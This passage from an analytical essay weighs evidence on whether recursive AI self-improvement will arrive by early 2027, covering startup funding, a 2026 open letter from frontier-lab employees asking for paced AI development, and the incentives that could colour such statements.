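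People also show what they expect by where they put their money and careers. Several young companies are betting on self-improving AI, including Mirendil, Noeri and Recursive, whose benchmark records are described above. Sakana AI, which helped create the Darwin Gödel Machine, has an RSI Lab. Founders and researchers with these qualifications could find well-paid work almost anywhere in AI, so their choice to work on self-improvement is some evidence that they think it is promising.

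The funding is decent evidence that informed people don't consider recursive self-improvement absurd, but very weak evidence that they expect it by February 2027. If an investor puts $100 million into a company pursuing it and would own shares worth $2 billion if the company succeeded, the investment breaks even on average with just a one in 20 chance of success. Venture funds also wait years for their returns, so an investor could put money into self-improving AI while thinking Ba's forecast was nonsense.

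### Asking to be slowed down

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. By August, according to Field, it had 1,224 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and the startup Thinking Machines. They wrote that their companies "could be close to automating AI research" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

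This statement is better testimony than a farewell post because it comes from many people with access to several companies' internal work, and they were asking for something that could reduce the value of their own shares. However, the wording is cautious. "Could be close" includes no date or probability, and someone who put the chance at 20% could honestly sign it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Among other measures, he proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. With training runs of about three months, this would cut the number of model generations per year from four to a little over two. The proposal implies that he expects models to contribute a great deal to their successors fairly soon. It is unlikely to become law before Ba's deadline, but if companies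 voluntarily adopted something like it, Ba's forecast could fail because they had chosen to slow down.

Sceptics reply that the people making these claims benefit from them. A company that says it is close to self-improving AI sounds valuable to investors and important to governments. Toner and colleagues noted that labs may share information selectively "to support certain narratives". Even a call for restraint can be self-serving, since a market leader gains if the companies behind it have to stop. The article that reported Clark's forecast raised this suspicion but said that Anthropic's leaders seemed sincere.

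That last suspicion fits some signatories better than others. The chief scientists of Meta and Thinking Machines signed too, although neither company was leading the field in July 2026 and a slowdown would have made it harder for them to catch up. Most of the other signatories were ordinary employees with no say in strategy, though many presumably owned shares.

The general point about incentives is sound and applies to Ba as much as to anyone. One way to allow for it is to give more weight to statements that don't help the speaker. For example, Anthropic wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was "not inevitable", in the same passage that warned it could arrive before most institutions were ready. OpenAI's choice of 2028 for its automated researcher deserves similar weight, since an earlier date would have pleased investors more.
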